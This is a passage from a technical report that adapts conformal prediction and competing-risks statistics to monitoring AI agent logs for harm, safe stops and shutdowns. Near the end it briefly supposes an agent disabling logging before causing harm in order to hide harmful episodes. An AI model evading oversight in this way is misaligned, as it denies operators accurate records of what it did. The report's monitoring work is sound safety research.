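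Corrections of this kind can tolerate errors in one of the two models. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (Jain, Zhang and Bates, 2026) shows why for a closely related estimate of survival curves. It bounds the bias by the product of the censoring model's error and the event model's error at each time, summed over all times. The bias is therefore zero if either model has no error, and much smaller than either error if both are small.

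These results concern a single event. In a separate 2025 paper, Davidov and different co-authors extended the adaptive cutoff to general right censoring. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *When does conformal calibration need censoring weights?*, note that that paper's bound applies to one survival time and "does not treat a cause". They also mention an interval by Wang and colleagues (2026) whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. No published work appears to give a finite-sample lower bound designed for one cause of harm, with completion and shutdown as competing events.

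The closest method is Mao's, which predicts how much time a patient will spend in chosen states, such as at home or in hospital, up to a fixed horizon τ. If harm, completion, safe stop and shutdown are treated as states that an episode can't leave, the time the episode spends outside the harm state is min(T_k, τ), where T_k is the harm time, because a completed episode stays outside the harm state until the horizon. A lower bound on that time is therefore also a lower bound on T_k.

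Mao tests the method on data from heart-failure and breast-cancer patients and doesn't discuss this use, though the theory allows any number of final states. The theory also gives a lower limit on coverage in finite samples, and coverage approaches the target in large samples if either the model of censoring or the model of the patient's remaining history is correct. The horizon has to lie within the period that the data cover, so this bound can't show that the harm will never happen either.

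## Prediction sets for how an episode will end

A lower bound on the time to harm does not predict how an episode will end if no harm occurs. An operator may want to know this too, because a person should be available to take over if a safe stop is likely. A *prediction set* lists the plausible outcomes for a new task by a fixed step, the *horizon* t*, and can include "still running". The set must contain the true outcome in at least a fraction 1 − α of new episodes. Yang and Zhao worked out how to calibrate such sets for patients who can die of several causes, when some records end early. Nobody appears to have published such sets for agents, so their use on agent logs is this report's own derivation.

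### From probabilities to a set

An episode ends at step U. Its *label* Y is the way it ends if U ≤ t* and "still running" if U > t*. The method starts from any model that gives each label a probability, such as a multinomial logit model fitted to one row per step. The model's probability of an ending on a task with features x is written π(ending | x). The score of that ending is 1 − π(ending | x), so unlikely endings have scores near 1.

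The usual split conformal algorithm then sets a threshold q from the scores of the true endings in the calibration sample. The set for a new task contains every ending whose score is at most q. If q is 0.90, the set contains every ending with a probability of at least 0.10.

The probabilities in the next table are invented.

| Outcome by step 30 | Repair of auth.ts | Move of a production database |
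|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Still running | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Safe stop | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Shutdown | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Harm | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Prediction set | Completion, still running | Completion, still running, safe stop, harm |

The first set leaves out harm, although the model gives it a 3% chance. An ending left out of a set is unlikely but can still happen. "Still running" leaves open what happens after step 30. A set can be empty if the threshold is low. If q were 0.40, for example, no ending of the database job would be likely enough to enter its set.

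An analyst could build a prediction set without calibration by adding labels, from most to least probable, until their probabilities sum to at least 90%. Yang and Zhao tried this with a random forest on simulated data with three possible labels. The sets covered 93.6% to 97.3% of cases, but only because the last label added usually took the sum well past 90%. When they removed the excess by including the last label at random, coverage dropped to between 84.6% and 88.2%.

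Calibration corrects for a poor model by making the sets larger. In one test, Yang and Zhao gradually replaced the only informative feature in the training data with noise. Coverage stayed between 0.898 and 0.902 throughout, while the average set size in one family of simulations grew from 2.28 to 2.55 labels out of three. This correction is useful because a model's predicted probabilities can be far off, as Alberge and colleagues found for some neural networks.

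### Episodes without a label

A calibration episode has a known label if its record lasts until the episode ends or reaches the horizon, whichever comes first. If C is the step at which the record breaks off, the condition is C ≥ min(U, t*). For example, if a disk failure ends the record at step 12 while the agent is still working, any of the five labels could be correct by step 30, so the episode's label is unknown.

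*Complete-case calibration* drops such episodes and runs the algorithm on the rest. This selects on the outcome, because the log of an agent that finishes at step 5 only has to survive five steps, while the log of one still running at step 30 has to survive thirty. Long episodes are therefore underrepresented in the remaining sample. The guarantee still holds for future episodes whose logs survive, but an operator can't tell in advance which those will be.

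The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose 90% of logs survive from episodes that end before the horizon and 50% from episodes that reach it. Two agents each do one kind of task, the model predicts the true probabilities, and α is 0.1.

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Still running, all episodes | 60% | 10% |
| Completion, all episodes | 32% | 88% |
| Harm, all episodes | 8% | 2% |
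| Still running, complete cases | 45% | 6% |
| Completion, complete cases | 44% | 92% |
| Harm, complete cases | 11% | 2% |
| Set calibrated on all episodes | Still running, completion | Completion, still running |
| Its coverage | 92% | 98% |
| Set calibrated on complete cases | All three | Completion |
| Its coverage | 100% | 88% |

For the slow agent, "still running" is the most likely label. Losing many of those episodes raises harm's share of the remaining episodes above 10%, so the prediction set has to include harm. "Still running" is an unlikely label for the fast agent, and with fewer of those episodes, completion alone seems to be enough for 90% coverage, but actual coverage is lower.

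Yang and Zhao correct the selection with censoring weights. Each complete case counts

1 / G(min(U, t*) | X)

times, where G is again the probability that a record lasts that long on a task with the same features. In the example, the weights are 1/0.9 = 1.11 for episodes that end early and 1/0.5 = 2 for those that reach the horizon, which restores the original shares. Here U is the time of whatever ended the episode, so a completed episode has a weight like any other.

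### The weight of the new episode

Conformal prediction ranks the new episode among the old ones, so the new episode needs a weight too. That weight depends on when the episode will end, which isn't known yet. A method that predicts a time can try each candidate time and use the weight it implies. But a candidate ending such as "harm" doesn't determine a weight, because harm could come at step 3 or step 29.

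Yang and Zhao substitute the largest weight the new episode could have, A = 1/G(t* | X). This is correct if the episode reaches the horizon and too large if it ends earlier. With W as the sum of all the calibration weights, the threshold is the smallest q for which

(sum of the weights of calibration episodes with scores up to q) ≥ (1 − α) × (W + A).

A larger A never lowers q or shrinks the sets, so the substitute cannot reduce coverage. If the analyst has to estimate G, they must use the same estimate to compute A and the other weights.

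When W is smaller than A(1 − α)/α, no threshold is high enough and the set contains every ending. With A = 2 and α = 0.1, the calibration weights must add up to at least 18 to avoid this. If no logs are lost, the condition reduces to the usual minimum sample size.

### The coverage theorem and its penalty

The theorem requires three things. Among tasks with the same features, the loss of records must be unrelated to how and when the episode ends. Every task must have at least some minimum probability, g_min, that its record reaches the horizon. The analyst also has to fit the outcome model and the estimate Ĝ on separate training data. Then

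P(Y ∈ S(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Δ, with Δ = E|G/Ĝ − κ| / (2κ) and κ = E[G/Ĝ],

where S(X) is the prediction set and both G and Ĝ refer to the time min(U, t*).

The penalty Δ is zero if the estimate is exact or wrong by the same factor for every episode, since only the relative weights matter. Suppose half of all episodes reach the horizon, and 60% of their logs survive while the analyst's model predicts 50%. The model is right for the other half. The ratio G/Ĝ is then 1.2 for the first half and 1 for the second, κ is 1.1, and Δ is 0.1/2.2, or 4.5 percentage points. The guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 85.5%.

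An analyst can't compute Δ from real data because it depends on the true G. Yang and Zhao bound it by the largest error in Ĝ at any time up to the horizon, averaged over cases and divided by g_min². In one of their simulations, the averaged error was 0.019 and g_min was 0.05, so the bound was about 7.8, or 780 percentage points, while the actual penalty was 0.35 points. The bound exceeded α = 0.1 in every design they ran, so it is too loose to use.

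It does establish that if losses don't depend on the features, the penalty falls in proportion to one over the square root of the training sample size. In simulations, the penalty fell from 0.9 points with 500 cases to 0.1 points with 32,000. When losses depended on a feature that the censoring model ignored, the penalty stayed at about 10.7 points however many cases there were.

### How far complete cases miss the target

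In their main simulations, Yang and Zhao used the true probabilities as scores, so errors could not come from the outcome model. The target coverage was 0.90. They call a case "event-free" if no event has occurred by the horizon, which corresponds to "still running" for an agent's episode.

| Event-free at the horizon | Censoring rate | Coverage, complete cases | Coverage, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
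| 54% | 20% | 0.9053 | 0.9005 |
| 54% | 75% | 0.9380 | 0.9054 |
| 32% | 50% | 0.9008 | 0.9027 |
| 22% | 50% | 0.8723 | 0.9054 |

The pattern is the same as for the slow and fast agents. Error in a fitted model can hide the problem. On the data with 22% event-free cases, a random forest estimated the event-free share at 38.5%, and complete-case coverage rose to 0.916 because the model's error happened to offset the error from selection. An analyst can't count on this offset.

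Errors are larger when some groups lose far more records than others. In a second design, 40% of cases belong to a region where 30% are event-free at the horizon and each record has a 10% chance of lasting that long. In the other region, 95% are event-free and each record has a 90% chance of lasting to the horizon. For an agent, the first region could be database jobs that often crash the logging software, and the second could be long-running maintenance jobs that rarely do.

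Complete-case coverage in this design was 0.8294. Every set contained one label, so coverage must have been about 95% in the region with good records and about 65% in the other. Weights from a single censoring curve for both regions also gave 0.8294, because they can't restore the balance between regions. Weights estimated separately for each region raised coverage to 0.9496, with an average of 1.40 labels per set. Coverage exceeded the 0.90 target because a set can't include part of a second label.

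An analyst can also get the fitted probabilities wrong by treating competing events as censoring. For the earlier agent with a harm hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.09, this gives an estimated 18.2% chance of harm and 84.8% chance of completion by step 20. These add up to 103%, even before including the chance that the episode is still running.

Yang and Zhao built this mistake into 48 designs and calibrated on complete cases. Coverage was at least four standard errors below 0.90 in four designs, and the lowest value was 0.8920. It stayed above 0.90 in 37 designs, partly because selection raised it. Even in the worst case, the mistake left coverage less than one point below 0.90, compared with seven points in the design with two regions. The way records are lost can therefore affect coverage much more than this model error does, though the error still makes the probabilities misleading.

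Weights help only if the censoring model is about right. In one design, censoring depended on the feature that also predicted the outcome, and the scores understated the chance of being event-free by 60%. Coverage was 0.8349 using only complete cases and 0.8413 using weights that ignored the feature. Estimating the weights within ten bands of the feature raised coverage to 0.8988.

Mao's method, which adds predictions for the records that broke off, offers some protection against a wrong censoring model. In a simulation where high-risk patients tended to leave the study early, weights that ignored the risk factor gave 78.4% coverage against a 90% target. Adding predictions from a model that included the factor raised coverage to 91.1%, but when the prediction model also ignored it, coverage was 72.7%.

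Mao predicted times in that simulation, but the theory also covers predicting the most severe state a patient reaches by the horizon. For an agent, the states could be no attempt outside its limits, a blocked attempt, and harm. If a log ends early, after a blocked attempt, the most severe state is unknown, but a prediction set that contained only "no attempt" has already failed. Mao's method can count that failure, whereas complete-case calibration would discard the episode.

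### Whether to switch methods at 40% censoring

According to Yang and Zhao, *CONFIDE* (Dang, Nguyen and Vo, 2026) found that complete-case calibration covers too few cases, attributed this to the censoring rate, and recommended switching methods when the rate exceeds 40%. It reported coverage of just 14.3% on PBC, a dataset of patients with liver disease. A rule based on the censoring rate is plausible because the remaining records may resemble the population less as more are lost.

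Yang and Zhao argue that no censoring rate separates safe from unsafe cases. In one series of simulations, they halved the event-free probability that a random forest predicted, rescaled the other outcomes' probabilities to match, and varied only the censoring rate.

| Censoring rate | Complete-case coverage | What the 40% rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8953 | Keep complete cases |
| 40% | 0.8884 | Keep complete cases |
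| 55% | 0.8855 | Switch |
| 70% | 0.9015 | Switch |

The rule gives the wrong answer at 20% and 40%, where coverage is too low, and requires an unnecessary switch at 70%. Heavier censoring increases both the overcoverage from losing event-free cases when their label is the easiest to predict and the undercoverage from a model that understates their probability.

The 14.3% figure is also inconclusive. Dang and colleagues kept only patients with an observed event, and they predicted an interval for the event time instead of a set of causes. Yang and Zhao ran their own complete-case calibration on PBC and estimated its coverage at 0.914 and 0.921 for two horizons, but those estimates depend on a censoring model that they consider wrong for the data. They also object that the finite-sample guarantee in *CONFIDE* assumes exchangeability, which censoring puts in doubt.

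Model errors reduce complete-case coverage more when the censoring rate is high. Understating the event-free probability by 60% lowered coverage by less than one percentage point at 20% censoring, and by four to seven points at 70%. But there is little reason to wait for a high censoring rate before using weights. In all 16 comparisons with a fitted model, at censoring rates from 20% to 75%, the weighted sets were smaller on average than the complete-case sets, by 0.5% to 25.5%. Censoring in those comparisons didn't depend on any feature, which made the weights easy to estimate.

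### Calibrating within each ending

Prediction sets can have good overall coverage and still almost always omit a rare ending when it occurs, just as a lower bound can hold for 96% of episodes and fail in every episode where harm occurs. A rare ending has a low probability on nearly every task, so its score is nearly always above the threshold, which excludes it from the set. In a simulation from the appendix to Yang and Zhao's paper, one cause accounted for 15% of events. Overall coverage was 90.2%, but the sets included the rare cause in only 11.8% of the cases where it occurred.

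*Class-conditional calibration* uses a separate threshold for each ending. The threshold for harm comes only from calibration episodes that ended in harm. If there are 19 of these episodes and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest of their scores. If that score is 0.98, harm enters the set for every task with a predicted probability of harm of at least 2%. The repair of auth.ts has a predicted probability of harm of 3%, so its set would now include harm.

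The guarantee then applies to each ending separately. Of the episodes that will end in harm, at least 90% should have prediction sets that include harm. If the analyst has estimated the weights, this bound is reduced by a penalty.

Yang and Zhao tested this on 238,057 breast cancer patients in SEER, an American cancer registry. They predicted each patient's status 60 months after diagnosis, with a target of 0.90.

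| Status at 60 months | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Dead from the cancer | 0.576 | 0.897 |
| Dead from another cause | 0.262 | 0.900 |
| Alive | 0.988 | 0.900 |
| Average size of set, out of 3 | 1.08 | 1.67 |

With one threshold, overall coverage matched the target of 0.900, but coverage for deaths from other causes, which made up 5.7% of outcomes, was only 0.262. A second prediction model gave nearly the same coverage for these deaths (0.286). Only 1.9% of patients left observation before 60 months, so the comparison shows the effect of a rare outcome but barely tests the weights.

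Separate thresholds make the sets larger, and a warning that appears in nearly every set is of little use. In the simulation with the rare cause, separate thresholds raised that cause's coverage from 11.8% to 91.4% and the average set size from 1.84 to 2.42 labels out of three. But the rare cause then appeared in 90% of all sets, almost as often as in the cases where it occurred. The only informative feature in that simulation affected the common cause, so the model had almost no way to tell which cases were at risk of the rare one. An operator should check how often harm appears in the sets of episodes that end well.

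The method also needs enough examples of each ending. With no lost logs, an operator needs the usual minimum of nine harmed episodes at α = 0.1, or 99 at α = 0.01. If harm ends 1% of episodes, that requires about 900 episodes in total at α = 0.1 and 9,900 at α = 0.01. With fewer harmed episodes, every prediction set includes harm. Yang and Zhao use the same α for all endings, but the thresholds are separate, so an operator could choose a stricter α for harm than for completion.

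### Complete labels from agent logs

Most of these difficulties disappear if an operator can run every calibration episode until it ends or reaches the horizon. Suppose the horizon is 30 steps, every episode has a budget of at least 30, and no logs are lost. Every episode then has a known label for its status at step 30. An episode in which the agent finishes the task at step 9 is labeled "completion", and one that lasts all 30 steps is labeled "still running". In this case, ordinary split conformal prediction is enough, without weights or a censoring model.

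If budgets vary, the operator can either lower the horizon to the smallest budget or keep the horizon and drop every episode with a budget below it. The second option drops these episodes even if their labels are known, as the fixed-cutoff method does for lower bounds. If a coin toss gave each episode a budget of 20 or 40 steps, and the agent behaves the same under either, dropping the episodes with the smaller budget selects on the coin toss rather than the outcome, so the remaining episodes need no weights.

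Ignoring the episodes with short budgets discards harms that may be scarce. To keep them, the operator can use Yang and Zhao's weights, which are known exactly here. With the horizon still at 30 steps, an episode that ends by step 20 gets a weight of 1 whatever its budget, because both budgets would have revealed its label. An episode that lasts longer gets a weight of 2 if its budget was 40 and drops out if its budget was 20. The new episode gets the substitute weight of 2. The penalty Δ is zero because the operator doesn't have to estimate G.

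Lost logs are harder to deal with, especially if the agent can cause the loss. Yang and Zhao simulated a case in which the cause of an event also affects the chance of losing the record. When they made records of cases heading for the first cause about 20 times as likely to break off at any moment, the weighted sets' overall coverage fell only from 0.900 to 0.884, but their coverage of the first cause fell from 0.821 to 0.681. An agent that disables logging before it does harm could likewise reduce coverage of harmful episodes while barely changing overall coverage. Storing logs where the agent can't reach them would remove this cause of lost labels.

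## Repeated harms and harm that appears after completion

The bounds and prediction sets so far all stop at the first harm or the end of the episode, whichever comes first, so they miss repeated harms and harm that appears later. A single label per episode doesn't record whether an agent leaked data twice, and even a complete log leaves out harm that appears after the log ends.

- An agent pastes customer data into a public ticket, goes on working and does it again. The time to first harm is the same as if it had leaked once.
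- A permission check blocks an agent twice before a third attempt succeeds. The harm time is correct, but it leaves out two warnings.
- An agent repairs auth.ts, all the tests pass, and three weeks later the new code locks customers out. The episode counts as completed, with an infinite harm time.

### States an episode can pass through

A *multistate model* describes an episode as a path through states and gives each possible move its own hazard.

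| State | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Running | Harm, completion or a stop |
| Harmed but running | More harm, completion or a stop |
| Completed | Harm caused by the finished work |
| Harmed after completion | Repair, or more harm |
| Stopped | Nothing, if the agent left nothing half done |

"Stopped" covers safe stops and shutdowns. The condition in the last row matters because shutting down an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the tables unreadable. An analyst who wants to study warnings can add a state for episodes with a blocked attempt and no harm yet.

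The competing-risks model is a special case of the multistate model in which no path continues after the first event. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno (2021) compared a competing-risks model with a multistate model on 34,491 patients discharged from hospital after a hip fracture. The competing-risks model treated a second hip fracture as an endpoint, while the multistate model also followed patients from the second fracture to death. The two models gave almost identical estimates for the transitions they shared.

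Only the multistate model could estimate the risk of death after a second fracture. Its fitted values imply that a woman of average age had about a 27% chance of dying in the year after a second fracture, compared with about 18% in the year after leaving hospital with the first. Similarly, a competing-risks model can estimate how often agents cause a first leak, but not whether an agent that has leaked once is more likely to leak again.

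### Why completion doesn't rule out delayed harm

Completion is a competing risk for harm during the episode, but not for an outage that the finished code can cause only once it is in use. Entrop, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Estimation of the Mean Number of Events*, describe a similar case in hospitals. Discharge is "competing yet not terminal" because a patient who has gone home can no longer catch an infection in the ward but can still catch one elsewhere.

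For agents, the total risk can be derived by adding the two periods. If the first harm ends an episode, the chance of any harm by the end of follow-up is

P(harm during the episode) + P(completion) × P(delayed harm | completion).

The agent with a harm hazard of 0.01 and a completion hazard of 0.09 eventually causes harm in 10% of episodes and completes the other 90%. If 5% of its finished changes cause an outage within 90 days, the total is 10% + 4.5% = 14.5%. Making the agent finish sooner might double the completion hazard to 0.18 but also double the outage rate to 10%. Harm during the episode would then drop to 5.3%, and delayed harm would rise to 9.5%. The total would rise slightly to 14.7%, even though the harm recorded in the episode logs would almost halve.

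Delayed harm needs its own time scale, such as days since release. If a change went live last week, its 90-day outcome is still undecided, so the end of follow-up is censoring in the strict sense. The competing events also differ, and they include removing or replacing the code, since it can't cause another outage after that. Operators can trace an outage back to the agent only if they link each released change to the episode that produced it.

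The method for first-event bounds also works for released changes, with the days from release to analysis replacing the budget, provided that release dates are unrelated to how risky the changes are. Calibrating on 90-day outcomes requires changes that are at least 90 days old, and by then a newer model may have replaced the agent that wrote them.

### The number of harms

Let N(t) be the number of harms in an episode by step t. It can rise while the agent is running, and it stays constant after a terminal event. Here a harm doesn't end the episode unless it also stops the agent. If D is the step of the terminal event, the average number of harms is

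μ(t) = Σ P(D ≥ s) × r(s), summed over s = 1, …, t,

where r(s) is the average number of harms at step s among episodes still running. McCaw, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-value Based Mean Cumulative Count Regression*, give the same formula in continuous time. To estimate it, they multiply a Kaplan–Meier curve for the terminal event by the number of harms per case still under observation, then add up the products. If an episode can have at most one harm, N(t) is either 0 or 1 and its mean is the cumulative incidence. *Causal inference for the expected number of recurrent events* (2023) accordingly describes the mean as a generalisation of the cumulative incidence.

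Suppose a running agent causes 0.02 harms per step on average and has a 10% chance of finishing at the end of each step. The mean number of harms by step t is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). An analyst who treats completions as censored leaves out P(D ≥ s), the probability that the agent is still running at step s, and gets 0.02 × t.

| By step | Mean harms per episode | Estimate with completions censored |
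|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Censoring tasks at completion can overestimate harm. The estimated probability of a first harm can't exceed 100%, but the estimated mean number of harms has no upper limit. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) warn of this overestimate in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*.

Analysts can safely censor completions when estimating r(s), the harm rate among running episodes. *Smooth Penalized Marginal Intensity Models for Recurrent Event Data* explains that they must account for the terminal event's hazard when converting that rate into a mean.

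The mean can also depend on features of the task. The Ghosh–Lin model multiplies a baseline mean by a factor for the features:

E[N(t) | X] = μ₀(t) × exp(β · X).

In *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events*, Cortese and Scheike (2026) point out that the model needs no assumption about how one event affects the next, or how events relate to the ending. But β has the same weakness as the subdistribution hazard coefficients, because it combines the rate of harm with the length of the episode. If web access halves the completion hazard in the example above and leaves the harm rate unchanged, the long-run mean doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

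Past harms can help predict what a broken log is missing. In one of the models that Cortese and Scheike consider, each case has its own unobserved tendency to have events. By time t, its expected future rate is the average rate multiplied by

(1 + θ × N(t)) / (1 + θ × A(t)),

where A(t) is the average number of events that the model expects by then without a terminal event, and θ measures how much cases differ. If θ = 1 and A(t) = 0.5, the factor is 0.67 for an episode with no leaks and 2 for one with two leaks. If both logs break off at that point, the model expects three times as many further leaks from the second agent as from the first, for as long as both keep running. Cortese and Scheike also propose a simpler version that predicts from the event history without a full model of harms and endings.

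Some estimators handle repeated harms less well. Entrop and colleagues report low bias for their method in simulations where earlier events did not affect the rate of later ones. An agent that keeps using a leaked password would violate that condition.

### First harm, number of harms or time in a harmful state

Three invented episodes, each observed for 30 steps, show how much the choice of target can matter.

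| Episode | First harm | Number of harms | Steps in a harmful state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password leaks at step 5 and stops working at step 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Passwords leak at steps 20, 22 and 24, and each works for one more step | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| A customer database is public from step 10 to step 28 | 10 | 1 | 18 |

Each episode is the worst by one measure. The time to first harm matters for deciding when a person should take over. The number of harms matters if every leak means notifying another customer. The time spent in a harmful state matters most if the damage grows for as long as the data are exposed. Entrop and colleagues note that reporting only first events changes the question from hospitalisations to first hospitalisations.

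A fourth option is the area under the mean count, which McCaw and colleagues interpret as the total event-free time lost. A harm at step s adds 30 − s, as though its effects lasted until the horizon, so the three episodes score 25, 24 and 20. The exposed database ranks as the least serious because it became public later than the first password leaked, and the measure ignores repairs. Time in a harmful state is therefore the better measure for harms that someone can undo. That time has to include any period after completion, because an exposed database doesn't become private when the agent finishes.

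A mean also doesn't show how the harms are distributed. If 1,000 episodes average 0.2 leaks each, 200 of them could have one leak each, or ten could have twenty each. An operator who has to deal with individual episodes needs a prediction for each one, such as "at most two leaks".

### Predicting a summary of the whole history

Mao's method, mentioned earlier for its connection to lower bounds, produces conformal predictions of this kind. It can predict any summary of a path through a multistate model up to a fixed horizon τ. In Mao's experiments, it predicts time spent in certain states. Its use below for counting harms is derived from the general theory.

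1. Choose the horizon and the summary, Γ. This can be the number of harms by step 30, or the number of steps for which customer data were public.
2. Fit a model to the training episodes and use it to rank possible values of Γ from most to least plausible for each task. A threshold q then defines a prediction region. The simplest region for a count is "at most q harms" for every task.
3. For each calibration episode, keep track of the values of Γ that are still possible given what has happened so far. This *feasible set* can only shrink.
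4. Find the first moment at which the feasible set lies entirely inside or entirely outside the region. Mao calls this the *coverage determining time*. From then on, it is certain whether the region is correct, even if Γ itself is still unknown.
5. Estimate the region's coverage from the episodes whose logs lasted until that moment. Each episode that the region covers gets a weight of 1/G, where G is the probability that a log lasts that long.
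6. For logs that broke off before that moment, add a model's prediction of whether the region would have covered the episode. This is *augmentation*.
7. Choose the smallest region whose estimated coverage reaches ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/n, as in ordinary split conformal prediction.

Mao illustrates the third and fourth steps with a patient who dies on day 330 after spending 270 days at home. The target is the number of days at home in the year. For the interval from 140 to 340 days, coverage becomes certain on day 170, when the patient has spent at least 140 days at home and at least 25 in hospital. For the interval from 100 to 200 days, failure becomes certain on day 230, when the number of days at home passes 200.

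### At most two leaks

Suppose the region is "at most two leaks by step 30". A third leak by then immediately shows that the region is wrong. If there have been two or fewer leaks, the region could still fail until the episode reaches step 30 or ends in a way that rules out further leaks.

A storage fault after step 20 destroys the rest of the log for half the episodes, chosen at random. Episodes whose coverage was already certain by then get a weight of 1, and those settled later get a weight of 2 if their log survived. For the augmentation, a model predicts that an agent still running after step 20 will have at most two leaks in total with probability 0.9 if it has had none so far, and 0.6 if it has had two.

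| Episode | First 20 steps | After step 20 | Weighting only | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaks at steps 4, 9 and 13 | No longer matters | 0 | 0 |
| B | Leak at step 6, completion at step 15 | – | 1 | 1 |
| C | No leaks | No leaks by step 30 | 2 | 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 |
| D | No leaks | Log lost | 0 | 0.9 |
| E | Leaks at steps 5 and 17 | Third leak at step 26 | 0 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 |
| F | Leaks at steps 8 and 12 | Log lost | 0 | 0.6 |

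Both columns add up to 3, so both methods estimate coverage at 3/6, or 50%. They agree here because the fault destroyed one log of each pair. If it had also destroyed the log of episode C, weighting alone would give 1/6, or 17%, and augmentation 47%. If it had left the log of episode D intact and the agent had leaked nothing, the estimates would be 83% and 53%. The augmented estimate depends much less on which logs survive.

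The −0.6 keeps the estimate unbiased. Let I be 1 if the region covers an episode and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the model's prediction. An episode not yet settled at step 20 contributes 2I − m if its log survives and m if it doesn't. When half the logs survive, these contributions average to I whatever the value of m, so the average is correct even if the prediction is poor, provided the analyst knows the survival rate. If the analyst is wrong about the survival rate but m is correct, the average is still correct, because 2I − m averages to m and the episodes therefore contribute m on average however many logs survive.

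Mao's general formula has the double robustness described earlier, since its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. Only errors made before the coverage-determining time contribute to this bias, so settling coverage early also reduces it.

Early settlement doesn't improve plain weighting for this region, however. The weighted sum contains only covered episodes, so the early failure in episode A adds zero whether or not the rest of its log survives. An analyst can use such failures by estimating the failure rate instead, giving each episode's third leak a weight of 1/G at the step where it happened. Episode A then adds 1 and episode E adds 2, so the estimated failure rate is 3/6.

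When a region limits the time spent in a harmful state, coverage can also become certain before the run ends. If the region is "customer data public for at most five steps" and the data have stayed private for the first 25 of the 30 steps, coverage is certain because only five steps remain.

If the count includes outages after release, completing the task no longer settles the outcome of an episode. Episode B then stays undecided until the third harm occurs, someone removes the code or follow-up ends. The horizon has to be in days and can't be longer than the period for which at least some similar changes have been observed.

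### The guarantee and the simulations

Mao proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the coverage for new cases is at least

1 − α − e − r_C × r_Q / c, with e = (2/c − 1) × [√(π/(2n)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))].

Here c is a lower limit on the estimated probability that a record lasts until the horizon, r_C is the error in the hazard of losing a record, and r_Q is the error in the predicted coverage. The theorem and the weighting both require that, among cases with the same starting features, the loss of records is unrelated to the history.

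The margin e is large at realistic sample sizes. With 1,000 calibration episodes, δ = 0.05 and no lost logs, it is 7.8 percentage points. If only half the logs last until the horizon, it is 23.5 points, so a region with a 90% target is guaranteed to cover only 66.5% of new episodes, even if both models are correct. Reducing that margin to two points would take about 138,000 episodes. The formula shows that coverage approaches the target as the sample grows, but it is too conservative to be useful to an operator with a few hundred logs.

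Simulations give a better idea of typical performance. Mao simulated patients who could enter and leave hospital repeatedly before death, and predicted both their days alive and their days alive at home over a year. The target was 90% joint coverage, with 400 calibration patients. The table gives the results when 60% of patients left observation early, including the widths of the intervals for days alive.

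| Calibration method | Mean width | Median width | 90th percentile | Joint coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting to death or the horizon | 124.7 | 48.2 | 365.0 | 89.9% |
| Weighting to the coverage determining time | 70.6 | 48.6 | 149.0 | 88.8% |
| The same with augmentation | 46.9 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 89.8% |
| Complete records, for comparison | 45.7 | 45.8 | 54.5 | 89.9% |

The median widths are nearly the same, so the choice of method hardly matters in a typical run. The differences in the means come from a minority of runs with very wide intervals. With standard weighting, the average interval covered nearly the whole year in at least one run in ten, which is useless as a prediction. Avoiding such runs is an advantage because an operator normally has only one calibration sample and might not know if it is a bad one.

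The earlier simulation with a missing risk factor shows the limits of double robustness. When both models left the factor out, augmentation gave lower coverage than weighting alone (72.7% compared with 78.4%). For agents, the same unrecorded feature could easily be missing from both models. If impossible tasks lead to more leaks and also crash the logging software, and nobody records which tasks are impossible, neither model can correct for the resulting bias.

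On real data, the benefit depended on how many records were incomplete. In a heart-failure trial with 2,127 patients, the outcome was unknown for only 3.7%, and all three methods gave about 90% coverage, with intervals for days at home about 29 days wide. Among 686 women with breast cancer, 40.5% left observation in remission before the five-year horizon. Estimated coverage was 86.8% with standard weighting, 89.2% with the coverage determining time and 90.3% with augmentation. Logs of harm during an episode should usually resemble the heart-failure data, because an operator can store nearly all of the logs. Follow-up of released code is more like the cancer data, because many changes will be too recent to have a known outcome.

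### When the next event comes and what it is

A *marked temporal point process* models the order and timing of events, which a summary such as "two leaks" leaves out. It treats a log as a sequence of events, each with a time and a type, called its *mark*. Given the events so far, the model assigns a probability density to every combination of waiting time and type for the next event.

Dheur, Bosser and colleagues (2024) were the first to combine neural marked temporal point processes with conformal prediction, in *Distribution-Free Conformal Joint Prediction Regions for Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes*. Their simpler method calibrates an interval for an event's time and a set for its type, each with an error rate of α/2, and combines them. But every type in the set gets the same time interval, even if blocked attempts tend to come within three steps and completions only after twenty.

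Their other method uses the joint density. For each calibration case, the score is the total predicted probability of all combinations of time and type with a higher predicted density than the one that occurred. The conformal threshold for these scores determines how much of the density the region must include. The region for an agent might be "a blocked attempt within 1 to 4 steps, or completion within 15 to 25 steps". A type can have several separate intervals, or none if it is unlikely at every time.

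The coverage guarantee applies to the last recorded event of a new sequence, which limits its use for agent logs. Dheur and colleagues take one calibration case from each sequence, its last recorded event, with everything before it as the history. They use the quiet period between that event and the end of observation in training but not in calibration. Events that would have come after observation ended can't be in the sample, so long waits are underrepresented.

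The problem is worse if the log includes endings as events, because the last event of every finished episode is then a completion, a safe stop or a shutdown, unless a harm ended the episode. A leak after which the agent continued working would never be a calibration case. The region could have exactly 90% coverage for final events and still miss most leaks and blocked attempts in the middle of an episode.

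One repair, which follows from the earlier sections, is to use the first event after each episode starts and add "no event by step 30" as a possible outcome. As with the prediction sets, the ordinary split conformal guarantee then applies if every budget reaches step 30 and no logs are lost. Lost logs would require censoring weights.

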